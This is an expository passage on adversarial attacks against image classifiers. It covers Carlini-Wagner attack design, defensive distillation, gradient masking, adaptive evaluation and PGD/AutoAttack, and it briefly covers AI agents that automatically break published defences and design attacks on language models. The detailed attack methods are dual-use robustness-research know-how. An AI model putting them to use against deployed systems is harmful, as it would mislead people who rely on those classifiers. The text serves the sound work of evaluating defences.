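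Cross-entropy for the target is −ln pₜ, where pₜ is the target's probability. With two classes, it equals ln(1 + exp(2 − 4s)) in the linear example. It keeps falling as s grows, even after the label has changed, so a large c pushes the search beyond the boundary. The search stops at a length of 0.5, the distance to the boundary, when c is 0.5, but at 1.04 when c is 5 and at 1.54 when c is 50. With the logit-margin loss, all three values of c give 0.5.

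The difference was larger in the first version of the paper, which compared the losses in untargeted attacks on 1,000 random instances. The average perturbation length was 2.03 with cross-entropy and 1.11 with the logit-margin loss. An untargeted attack with cross-entropy searches for inputs that raise the loss for the correct label. That loss has no upper limit, so the search can always increase it by moving further from the original input. Carlini and Wagner report that this attack found "very strong, but very distant, adversarial examples".

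A loss on the probability itself fails for a different reason, which is that it can be almost flat near the original image, where the search starts. Suppose we multiply all the logits in the example by ten. The gap is now 20 and falls by 40 per unit of distance, so the boundary is still 0.5 away. The target's probability at the original image is about two in a billion, so the penalty for a probability below one half has a slope of only 8 × 10⁻⁸ there. Unless c is above about 220,000, the search gets stuck within 0.025 of the original image. Close to the boundary the slope is 10, and a c of 0.1 would be enough.

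No single c works well at both ends of this path. A c large enough to start the search is about two million times larger than necessary at the boundary, so distance has almost no influence there. This does no harm when the search can only move along a straight line, but an image can change in thousands of directions. Carlini and Wagner found that a large c often made the first steps too greedy. The search moved in whichever direction reduced the penalty fastest and ended further from the original image than necessary. With the logit-margin loss, the slope in the example is 40 along the whole path, so any c from 0.025 upwards reaches the boundary.

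Results from the first version of the paper fit this explanation. Attacks using three losses based directly on probabilities succeeded between 53% and 78% of the time. Attacks using a loss based on the logarithm of the probability that the image does not belong to its original class always succeeded, and their perturbations had an average length of 1.11, the same as with the logit-margin loss. The logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax, so this loss falls almost in proportion to the gap and levels off once the label has changed.

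Carlini's code checks whether the network outputs probabilities instead of logits. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, the code stops with an error and prints an instruction to supply the logits.

Other attacks have since adopted the loss. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) uses it in place of cross-entropy inside PGD to make the attack stronger. According to the paper, this works because the loss concentrates on the two most likely classes, and so on the decision boundary between them.

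### Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1

The perturbed image must also stay in the box [0,1]ᵈ. A simple way to ensure this is to clip the image after each gradient step, setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. But many optimisers use information from earlier steps to choose the next one, and clipping changes the image without updating that information.

Alternatively, the search can leave its variables unbounded and clip only the copy that enters the network. A variable can then drift far above 1, where small changes to it no longer affect the clipped image. Its gradient there is zero, so the search cannot lower it, even if that would be better.

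Carlini and Wagner used a change of variables instead. The search adjusts a number wᵢ for each pixel value, and the pixel value is

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so x′ᵢ lies between 0 and 1 whatever wᵢ is. For example, a wᵢ of 0 gives a mid-grey 0.5, a wᵢ of 1 gives 0.88 and a wᵢ of 3 gives 0.998. The search can therefore try any value of wᵢ, so any optimiser will work.

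The drawback is that a pixel value x′ᵢ changes less with wᵢ as x′ᵢ approaches 0 or 1. The slope of x′ᵢ with respect to wᵢ is 2x′ᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ), which is 0.5 at mid-grey but only 0.02 at a brightness of 0.99. A completely black or white pixel would need an infinite wᵢ, so Carlini's code shrinks the brightness range slightly before converting the image.

The choice of loss affected perturbation size more than the method of enforcing the box constraint did. In the untargeted comparison, the logit-margin loss gave perturbations with an average length of 1.11 with the change of variables, 1.16 with a clipped copy and 1.27 with clipping after each step.

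### Running the search

For a given c, the attack starts near the original image and adjusts w step by step. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each variable by the recent size of its gradient. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam needed about a tenth as many steps. Scaling each variable separately probably helps because the change of variables makes the gradients for very dark and very bright pixels small.

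If c is too small, the search stops before the label changes, as in the linear example. If it is too large, the search becomes greedy. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure.

Carlini and Wagner tested using the smallest successful c by running the attack with one of the probability-based losses and values of c between 0.01 and a million. The attack rarely succeeded with c below 1, worked about equally well with c from 1 to 100, and found longer perturbations with c above 100. The smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the shortest one found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

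The attack is slow because it runs a separate optimization for each value of c. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each instance and ran 10,000 Adam steps for each value, or 200,000 steps per instance, although 1,000 steps per value usually came close to the final result.

Gradient descent can also settle in a local minimum, where every small move worsens the result although a better solution exists elsewhere. To reduce this risk, the L2 attack repeats the search from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In the first version of the paper, these restarts shortened the perturbations by 12% on average.

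Restarts do not always help. When Carlini, Katz and colleagues computed the exact minimum distance on a very small MNIST network, they found that taking random steps before the descent made little difference. The search did reach the nearest error if it began with a small step towards it, but an attacker does not know that direction in advance. If the attack did badly for one target, it often did badly for other targets from the same image. In the worst cases, the descent at first moved away from the nearest error for most targets.

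The search treats brightness as continuous, so the attack's last step is to round each value to the nearest level that an image file can store. If rounding undoes the misclassification, the attack can change pixel values one at a time until it restores the wrong label.

Rounding to whole brightness levels had little effect on earlier attacks. A fast gradient sign step of 0.1, for example, changes each value by about 25 levels. The Carlini-Wagner attacks find much smaller perturbations, with an average length of 0.32 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 colour image, that would be a sixth of a level per value, which rounding would erase. An image with whole brightness levels at that distance can differ from the original in at most about 6,700 values, or 2.5% of them.

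### Asking for a confident error

With the penalty as described so far, the search stops as soon as the target draws level. Carlini and Wagner's full version has a parameter κ that makes it continue:

penalty = max(gap(x′), −κ)

The penalty now keeps falling until the target leads by κ. In the linear example with κ = 2, this happens when the perturbation has length 1 and the gap is −2. That is twice the previous length, and c has to be at least 0.5 instead of 0.25. With two classes, a lead of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence in the wrong label.

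Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they measured distances. Larger values are useful for fooling one network with examples made on another.

### The L0 attack

Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly, because a pixel counts as one whether it changes by 0.001 or by 1. Carlini and Wagner instead use the L2 attack repeatedly and let it change fewer and fewer pixels:

1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change.
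2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of the penalty at that pixel. The product estimates how much the pixel helped to lower the penalty.
3. Return the least helpful pixel to its original value and fix it there for good.
4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, and continue until it fails. The last success is the result.

Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and the penalty falls by 0.1 per unit of that change, while another has changed by 0.1 and the penalty falls by 2 per unit. Their contributions are 0.05 and 0.2, so the attack fixes the first pixel at its original value, even though it changed more. When Carlini and Wagner ranked pixels by the size of their change alone, the final perturbations changed 50% more pixels.

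JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding the most promising ones. Carlini and Wagner argue that removing pixels is better because the attack always has a working perturbation, and it is easier to find the unnecessary pixels in that perturbation than to guess which pixels will be necessary in a future one.

Each round starts from the previous solution, which saves many steps because fixing one more pixel usually changes the solution only slightly. The attack also begins with a very small c and doubles it whenever the search fails. In Carlini's code, c starts at 0.001 and has a limit of two million. To save more time, the code can fix several pixels per round, up to about 0.3 times the square root of the number that have changed. For example, it can fix up to ten pixels when 1,024 have changed and up to three when 100 have.

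### The L∞ attack

Carlini and Wagner first tried to minimise the largest change directly, together with the penalty for the label, and got very poor results. Suppose two pixel values have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The L∞ term has a gradient only for the larger change, so a step can reduce the 0.50 while the 0.49 grows. The next step then does the reverse, and the search can keep alternating with almost no progress.

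Their solution is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · max(gap(x + δ), 0) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0), summed over all pixel values i

With the threshold τ at 0.45, the changes of 0.50 and 0.49 both exceed it, so gradient descent reduces them together. τ starts at 1, which allows any change. Whenever the attack finds an adversarial example whose changes are all below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that example. It stops when it can no longer get every change below τ. Lowering τ from 1 to 0.013, the average result for random targets on CIFAR-10, takes about 41 rounds. As in the L0 attack, c starts very low and doubles after each failure.

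### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner tested the final versions, published in 2017, on three networks. Their MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 99.5%, and their CIFAR-10 network had 80%. The CIFAR-10 accuracy was well below the best of the time because they wanted to match the network in an earlier paper on a defence. The first version of their paper used a different CIFAR-10 network, with 85%. For ImageNet they used Inception v3, an existing network whose five most likely classes included the correct label for 96% of images.

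Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception v3 labelled correctly. For each image, they recorded the distance between the original and the altered version for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest one. The table shows the average distances on CIFAR-10. Attacks succeeded every time unless a success rate is given in brackets.

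| Attack | Norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA, using logits | L0 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA, using probabilities | L0 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Iterative gradient sign | L∞ | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
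| Fast gradient sign | L∞ | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |

The L2 attack found errors at a fifth of DeepFool's distance. On this network, at least, a robustness estimate based on DeepFool would therefore have been five or more times too high, although Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had believed that DeepFool's perturbations were good approximations of the smallest possible ones. On MNIST the difference was smaller, with an average distance of 1.36 for the L2 attack and 2.11 for DeepFool.

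The averages for the easiest target on CIFAR-10 are probably too low for every attack. The first 1,000 test images include some that the network already misclassifies, and for those the easiest wrong label requires no change. Carlini and Wagner left such images out on ImageNet for this reason. If a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images had a distance of 0, the L2 average for the others would be about 0.21 instead of 0.17. DeepFool's average would rise in the same proportion, so the comparison between the two attacks would not change.

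On ImageNet, the older attacks struggled to reach a chosen label:

| Attack | Norm | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| Carlini-Wagner | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Iterative gradient sign | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Fast gradient sign | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | – (0%) |

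With a thousand classes, trying every target would have taken too long, so Carlini and Wagner approximated the two extremes with 100 random targets per image. JSMA is missing from the table because it could not run on images of this size. It searches every pair of pixel values at each step, and each image has about 2³⁶ (69 billion) pairs.

On ImageNet, an untargeted L0 attack had to change an average of only 48 of 89,401 pixels, or about 0.05% of the image. Reaching the least likely label required changing 5,200 pixels, or about 6%. Carlini and Wagner point out that distances on different datasets are hard to compare because the images differ so much in size. For example, the L0 attack changed more pixels on ImageNet than on MNIST, but a much smaller share of them.

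The improvement was smallest in L∞. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, iterative gradient sign found smaller perturbations than the new attack, averaging 0.0078 against 0.0092, although the paper's abstract describes the new attacks as "never worse" than earlier ones. The difference is only about a third of a brightness level, and the new attack did better for random and hard targets. However, its advantage over the iterative method is modest on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and the iterative method is about ten times faster.

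Carlini and Wagner also overstate how small a change can give an ImageNet picture any desired label. They write that they need to flip only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes each value by one brightness level, or 0.0039. But their average perturbation is about one and a half levels for a random target and two and a half for the least likely target. Only their untargeted average, 0.004, is about one level. One level may have been enough for some images and targets, but not for all.

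The comparisons also depend on how well Carlini and Wagner implemented the older attacks. The first version of the paper compared the L2 attack with their own implementation of Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack. On CIFAR-10, L-BFGS succeeded 83% of the time with an average distance of 3.13, while the new attack's average distance was 0.31. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found L-BFGS almost as good as DeepFool on their own CIFAR-10 network. Some of the tenfold difference may therefore come from the implementation or the choice of network.

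In another experiment, Carlini and Wagner started from a completely black image and looked for the smallest change that would make the MNIST network classify it as each digit. The network already classified the black image as a 1, so that digit needed no change. When Papernot and colleagues did this with JSMA, the perturbed images for 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly looked like those digits, which suggested that the network might need the right shape to be present. With Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks, none of the images looked like a digit, so the shapes JSMA produced were not necessary for the classification.

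The best evidence of how close the attacks come to the true minimum is from a small MNIST network for which Carlini, Katz and colleagues could prove the minimum distance. They tested a version of the attack adapted to L∞ and L1. The L∞ perturbations it found were on average about 12% larger than the minimum, both on the ordinary network and on an adversarially trained copy. In L1, the perturbations it found on the adversarially trained copy were on average 6% larger. These networks had fewer than 100 hidden units, and nobody could run the same check on a network the size of Inception v3.

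The attacks' main practical weakness is that they are slow. In 2017 they took at most a few minutes per image. That hardly matters to someone who wants to fool one classifier once, but it matters much more for adversarial training, which has to attack every training image many times. Rony (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, still called the L2 attack the state of the art for small perturbations but considered it impractical for training because it took too many steps.

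Five years later, in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) wrote that the main thing the paper got right was choosing gradient descent. Researchers have since developed faster attacks, but some still use the original ones. For example, *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses the L2 attack alongside AutoAttack.

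## Defences that made attacks fail without removing the errors

Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks to test defensive distillation, which in 2016 was one of the few defences that seemed to work. It had lowered the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded every time. Distillation had made the gradients that earlier attacks followed too small for a computer to represent, but had left the errors near each image in place.

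### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network labels each training image with its probabilities for all the classes, known as soft labels, and a smaller network learns from these. The soft label for a handwritten 7 might be 80% "7" and 20% "1", which contains more information than the plain label "7". Papernot and colleagues, who also designed JSMA, turned the method into a defence. They used two networks of the same size and divided the logits by a constant, the temperature T, before the softmax. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 5, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 0.936 at T = 1, the ordinary softmax, but at T = 100 the three probabilities are 0.341, 0.331 and 0.328. The defence has four steps:

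1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Use the second network to classify new images at a temperature of 1.

Soft labels were meant to keep the second network from overfitting, and so remove the "blind spots" where some researchers thought adversarial examples lay. The first results looked strong, with the attack's success rate on MNIST falling from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

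### Why the older attacks failed

The cause was the change in temperature between training and use. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to reach the same confidence. When the network classifies new images, the softmax no longer divides them. In the example, the logits would have to grow to 500, 200 and 100 to give a probability of 0.936 at T = 100. At T = 1, those logits give the second class a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds both the probability and its gradient to zero.

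Carlini and Wagner found that the L1 norm of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. L-BFGS and DeepFool failed on the distilled network because the gradient they used was almost always exactly zero. L-BFGS worked again with a loss based on the logits, and dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before the softmax also restored its gradient. This division does not change any predicted label, so the errors must already have been there.

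The version of JSMA that uses the logits failed for a different reason. It gives equal weight to changes in every logit, although raising one from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the probabilities. It can therefore reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 because the same pixel raises the logit of a class whose probability stays near zero by 15. Distillation enlarges these irrelevant changes. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

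In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence with three minor changes to JSMA, one of which was the division by T. The attack's success rate against a distilled MNIST network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with an average of 36 pixels changed. The modified attack succeeded only 86% of the time against an ordinary network, although the comparison is not quite fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

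### Distances before and after

The three Carlini-Wagner attacks use the logits directly, and they found an error for every image and target tested. The table shows the average distances for random targets.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

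Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "added almost no value". That is fair for MNIST but too strong for CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L∞ distances rose by about 80%. These distances are upper bounds, so part of the rise may only reflect the attack working less well on the distilled network. Even if the whole rise is real, the gain is modest, because the average L∞ distance of 0.023 is still within the common budget of 8/255, or 0.031. That average is for a random target, and the easiest target would need a smaller change.

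They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the average distance at which the new L2 attack found errors had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. Raising the temperature therefore made JSMA fail without moving the errors farther from the inputs. The experiment covered only MNIST, so it does not explain the longer distances on CIFAR-10.

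### Transfer as a test

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tested them on the distilled one. To make the examples more likely to transfer, they increased κ, the amount by which the wrong class's logit must exceed every other logit.

They first tried this with two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. The share of examples that fooled the second network rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it.

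A defence that only disrupts gradients cannot stop a transfer attack, so Carlini and Wagner recommended transfer as a test for any new defence. Raising the attack's confidence parameter, κ, usually requires a larger perturbation, so the test is fair only if the examples stay within the defence's stated limit on perturbation size. Passing the test is weak evidence of robustness, as is passing a test on any stored set of adversarial examples.

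### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail even though there are still misclassified inputs close to the original image. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), masking changes only the direction of the gradient, whereas real robustness requires a decision boundary further from the image.

Gradient masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines networks that classify images of ballots. After training, some were so confident that rounding made their output probabilities exactly 0 and 1 and their gradients zero. Using a different loss in the attack avoided the zero gradients.

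In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, to find out how common masking was. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masking that follows from the design of the defence, which Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients and divide into three types.

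Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with the digits 1111110000, and a tiny change in the pixel usually changes none of the digits. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence unchanged but calculated the gradient as if this step were a similar smooth function.

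Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices, such as resizing and padding each image at random before classifying it. A gradient for one choice may be useless for the next. Averaging the gradient over a sample of the choices was enough to defeat this defence, although the researchers who proposed it had dismissed an attack on all of them as "computationally impossible".

Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a long chain of computations. PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network that estimates how probable an image is, to make each input more probable before classifying it. Gradients calculated through every step of this process are far too small or too large, but an attacker can avoid the calculation by using a simple approximation.

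| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues report fully circumventing six of the seven defences and partly circumventing the seventh, Defense-GAN, which their attack fooled on only 45% of MNIST images. They did not refute the claims of the other two papers, both based on adversarial training. The better of those two networks had a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored only 30% at the same budget. Adding the encoding had made the network less robust, because it had trained against a weak attack and could not resist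 a stronger one.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that a gradient-based attack misses.
- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.

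An attack with more freedom or information should do at least as well as one with less, so if it does worse, its search has failed. In the paper that introduced thermometer encoding, for example, the white-box attack left the adversarially trained version with 80% accuracy, but examples transferred from another network reduced it to 67%.

In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues add further checks. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If doubling the number of steps finds more errors, the original search had not finished. If an attack still fails after the researchers switch off a defence's randomness or remove its protective parts, the attack is probably faulty. A new attack should also break a network already known to be fragile.

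They also recommend combining attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a network on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another on images 4 to 7. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, so a paper that reports only the strongest single attack would give 60%. But an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image, so the robust accuracy is at most 30%.

Carlini and colleagues warn against treating their list of checks as proof of a defence's quality. An ineffective defence can pass every check, and some of the strongest defences do not pass them all.

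### Adaptive evaluation

The most important recommendation is to test a defence with an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of how the finished defence works. Standard attacks with standard settings have been tuned on earlier networks and may fail on a new one for trivial reasons. Defenders therefore have to ask why an attack failed and try to fix the attack, as Carlini and Wagner did with JSMA.

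Testing defences with adaptive attacks quickly became common but did not solve the problem. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any defence papers included such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen recent defences they chose from leading conferences, although almost all of these had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

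Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss that measured success poorly, so even finding its highest value could have missed an error. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques. But no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

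### Claims overturned since 2024

Defences with the same weaknesses have kept appearing. Sabre, published at a leading security conference in 2024, filters an image before classifying it. Its developers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time at a budget of 8/255, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence. They also reported an accuracy of about 93% at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is impossible. On a speech dataset, accuracy rose from 84% without an attack to 96% under one. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, had GPT-4 look for problems in the Sabre paper, and it pointed out both of these.

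The cause was an error in the evaluation code that replaced a useful gradient with a poor approximation. Correcting one line reduced the robust accuracy to 0%. The developers released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each one on CIFAR-10. One contained a rounding step whose gradient pointed away from the errors. Another had a gradient of exactly zero and appeared 90% robust. In the last, the developers' attack raised accuracy to 100%, and reversing the attack's direction lowered it to 4%.

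A more promising defence from the same year, called "ensemble everything everywhere", combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions with predictions from several layers of the network. It had passed AutoAttack. Its gradients also looked meaningful to people, as those of robust networks often do. An attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like features. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions masked the gradients. They tested successively stronger attacks on 100 images from each dataset:

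| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a simplified copy, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Best result for each image from two tuned attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest improvement to the attack came from running PGD for longer on CIFAR-100 and from transfer on CIFAR-10. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found a bug in the first version of this evaluation that allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but the classifier kept some accuracy under it.

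Better evaluations of DiffPure, a defence from 2022, have lowered its estimated robust accuracy, but not to near zero. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images step by step. The aim is to remove the perturbation along with the noise. Computing the full gradient through dozens of these steps takes a lot of memory, so early evaluations used approximations. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared several evaluations on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The simplest approximation gave a robust accuracy of 81.4%, the original evaluation 71.3% and a 2023 method 51.1%. The paper's own attack, which used the full gradient and averaged over the defence's randomness, gave 45.8%, and running the attack for more steps did not lower this further.

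The simplest approximation assumes that cleaning hardly changes the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but that diffusion models substantially change even clean images. The estimate of 45.8% may also be too high. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work that found incorrect gradients in attacks on this type of defence. It also cites evidence that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some settings.

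A defence can mask gradients without randomness or abrupt steps. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), a network made entirely of smooth components appeared to have a robust accuracy of 90.8% on a sample of CIFAR-10 images, but its true robust accuracy was below 20%. Privacy research has had the same problem. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) tested defences against attacks that reconstruct training images from a network, and found that simple adaptive changes to the attacks recovered substantially more information despite most of the defences.

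### Agents that test defences

Checking defences takes a lot of expert work. In 2019, only about one paper re-evaluated defences for every ten that proposed them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could do this work. They collected 51 working implementations of published defences and added 24 simplified versions from a student course. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and it succeeded if it reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unmodified images.

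The best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got the classifier running in a suitable form for 31, obtained gradients for 22, and produced a working attack with a single gradient step for 13 and with repeated steps for 11. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right repair. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified versions, so much of the difficulty came from messy research code. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library.

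These results from early 2025 are a poor guide to what current models can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although they did much worse without access to those methods. This weakens the 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, but *Claudini* did not test attacks on defended image classifiers.

The result of an automated evaluation also depends on which attacks it includes. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses the fast gradient sign method as its main gradient-based test of robustness. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 against relying on that method alone, because a network with masked gradients can resist it almost perfectly.

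## Later attacks and the search for the smallest perturbation

The Carlini-Wagner attacks find small perturbations, but the L2 attack can take 200,000 steps for one image because it repeats the search for each value of c it tries. Later researchers reduced this computation in two ways. Some looked for any perturbation within a fixed size limit that caused an error, rather than the smallest one. Others still looked for the smallest perturbation but did so without c.

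The fixed-budget problem is easier than finding the smallest perturbation. If a step takes the image outside the permitted ball, the attack can move it back to the nearest point inside. Rony points out that no such simple move can make an image misclassified. However, a fixed-budget attack has to run again for every point on the robustness curve.

### Projected gradient descent

The best-known fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats the fast gradient sign step many times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it was about as strong as any attack that relies only on gradients. For an L∞ budget, each step is

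x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ))

where J is the network's loss at x⁽ᵏ⁾ and α is the step size. Π is the projection back into the ball. In L∞ it treats each pixel value separately. If the original value is 0.50, the budget is 0.03 and a step takes the value to 0.54, the projection moves it back to 0.53. In L2 the projection shortens the whole perturbation. With a budget of 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.8 keeps its direction, and every change in it shrinks to 62.5% of its size.

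The loss usually has many local maxima inside the ball, so researchers often run PGD several times from random starting points. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points around single images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended in very different places but at almost the same loss. The team conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher losses.

If every restart reaches a similar loss, more restarts should add little. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that going from 5 to 20 restarts lowered one network's robust accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. But restarts may also reach similar losses because they all fail in the same way.

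### A step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss. Suppose the image can move only along a line, the loss is highest 0.30 from the start, and the step size is 0.25. PGD moves to 0.25, overshoots to 0.50, returns to 0.25, and keeps alternating between the two. A tiny step size would avoid this problem, but PGD might run out of steps before getting close to the maximum.

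Their version, Auto-PGD or APGD, starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole ball. With 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has not risen since the last check and the step size did not change then. After each halving, the search restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. Each step also includes a quarter of the previous movement as momentum. The user only has to choose the number of steps.

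Croce and Hein also proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(correct logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For logits of 5, 2 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −3/4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change this loss, but it would make the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero, as happened with defensive distillation.

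They compared the search methods and losses on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ perturbations. The table shows the average robust accuracy under each attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. The PGD row uses the fixed step size that most often worked best.

| Search | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.8% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| APGD | 54.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |

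Replacing cross-entropy changed robust accuracy by four to five points, while adjusting the step size changed it by only one or two. The logit-margin loss that Carlini and Wagner chose in 2016 was almost as good as DLR on average. On individual networks, however, it left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and at most 5 points lower.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein then combined four attacks into AutoAttack:

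- APGD with cross-entropy
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack aimed at the same nine classes
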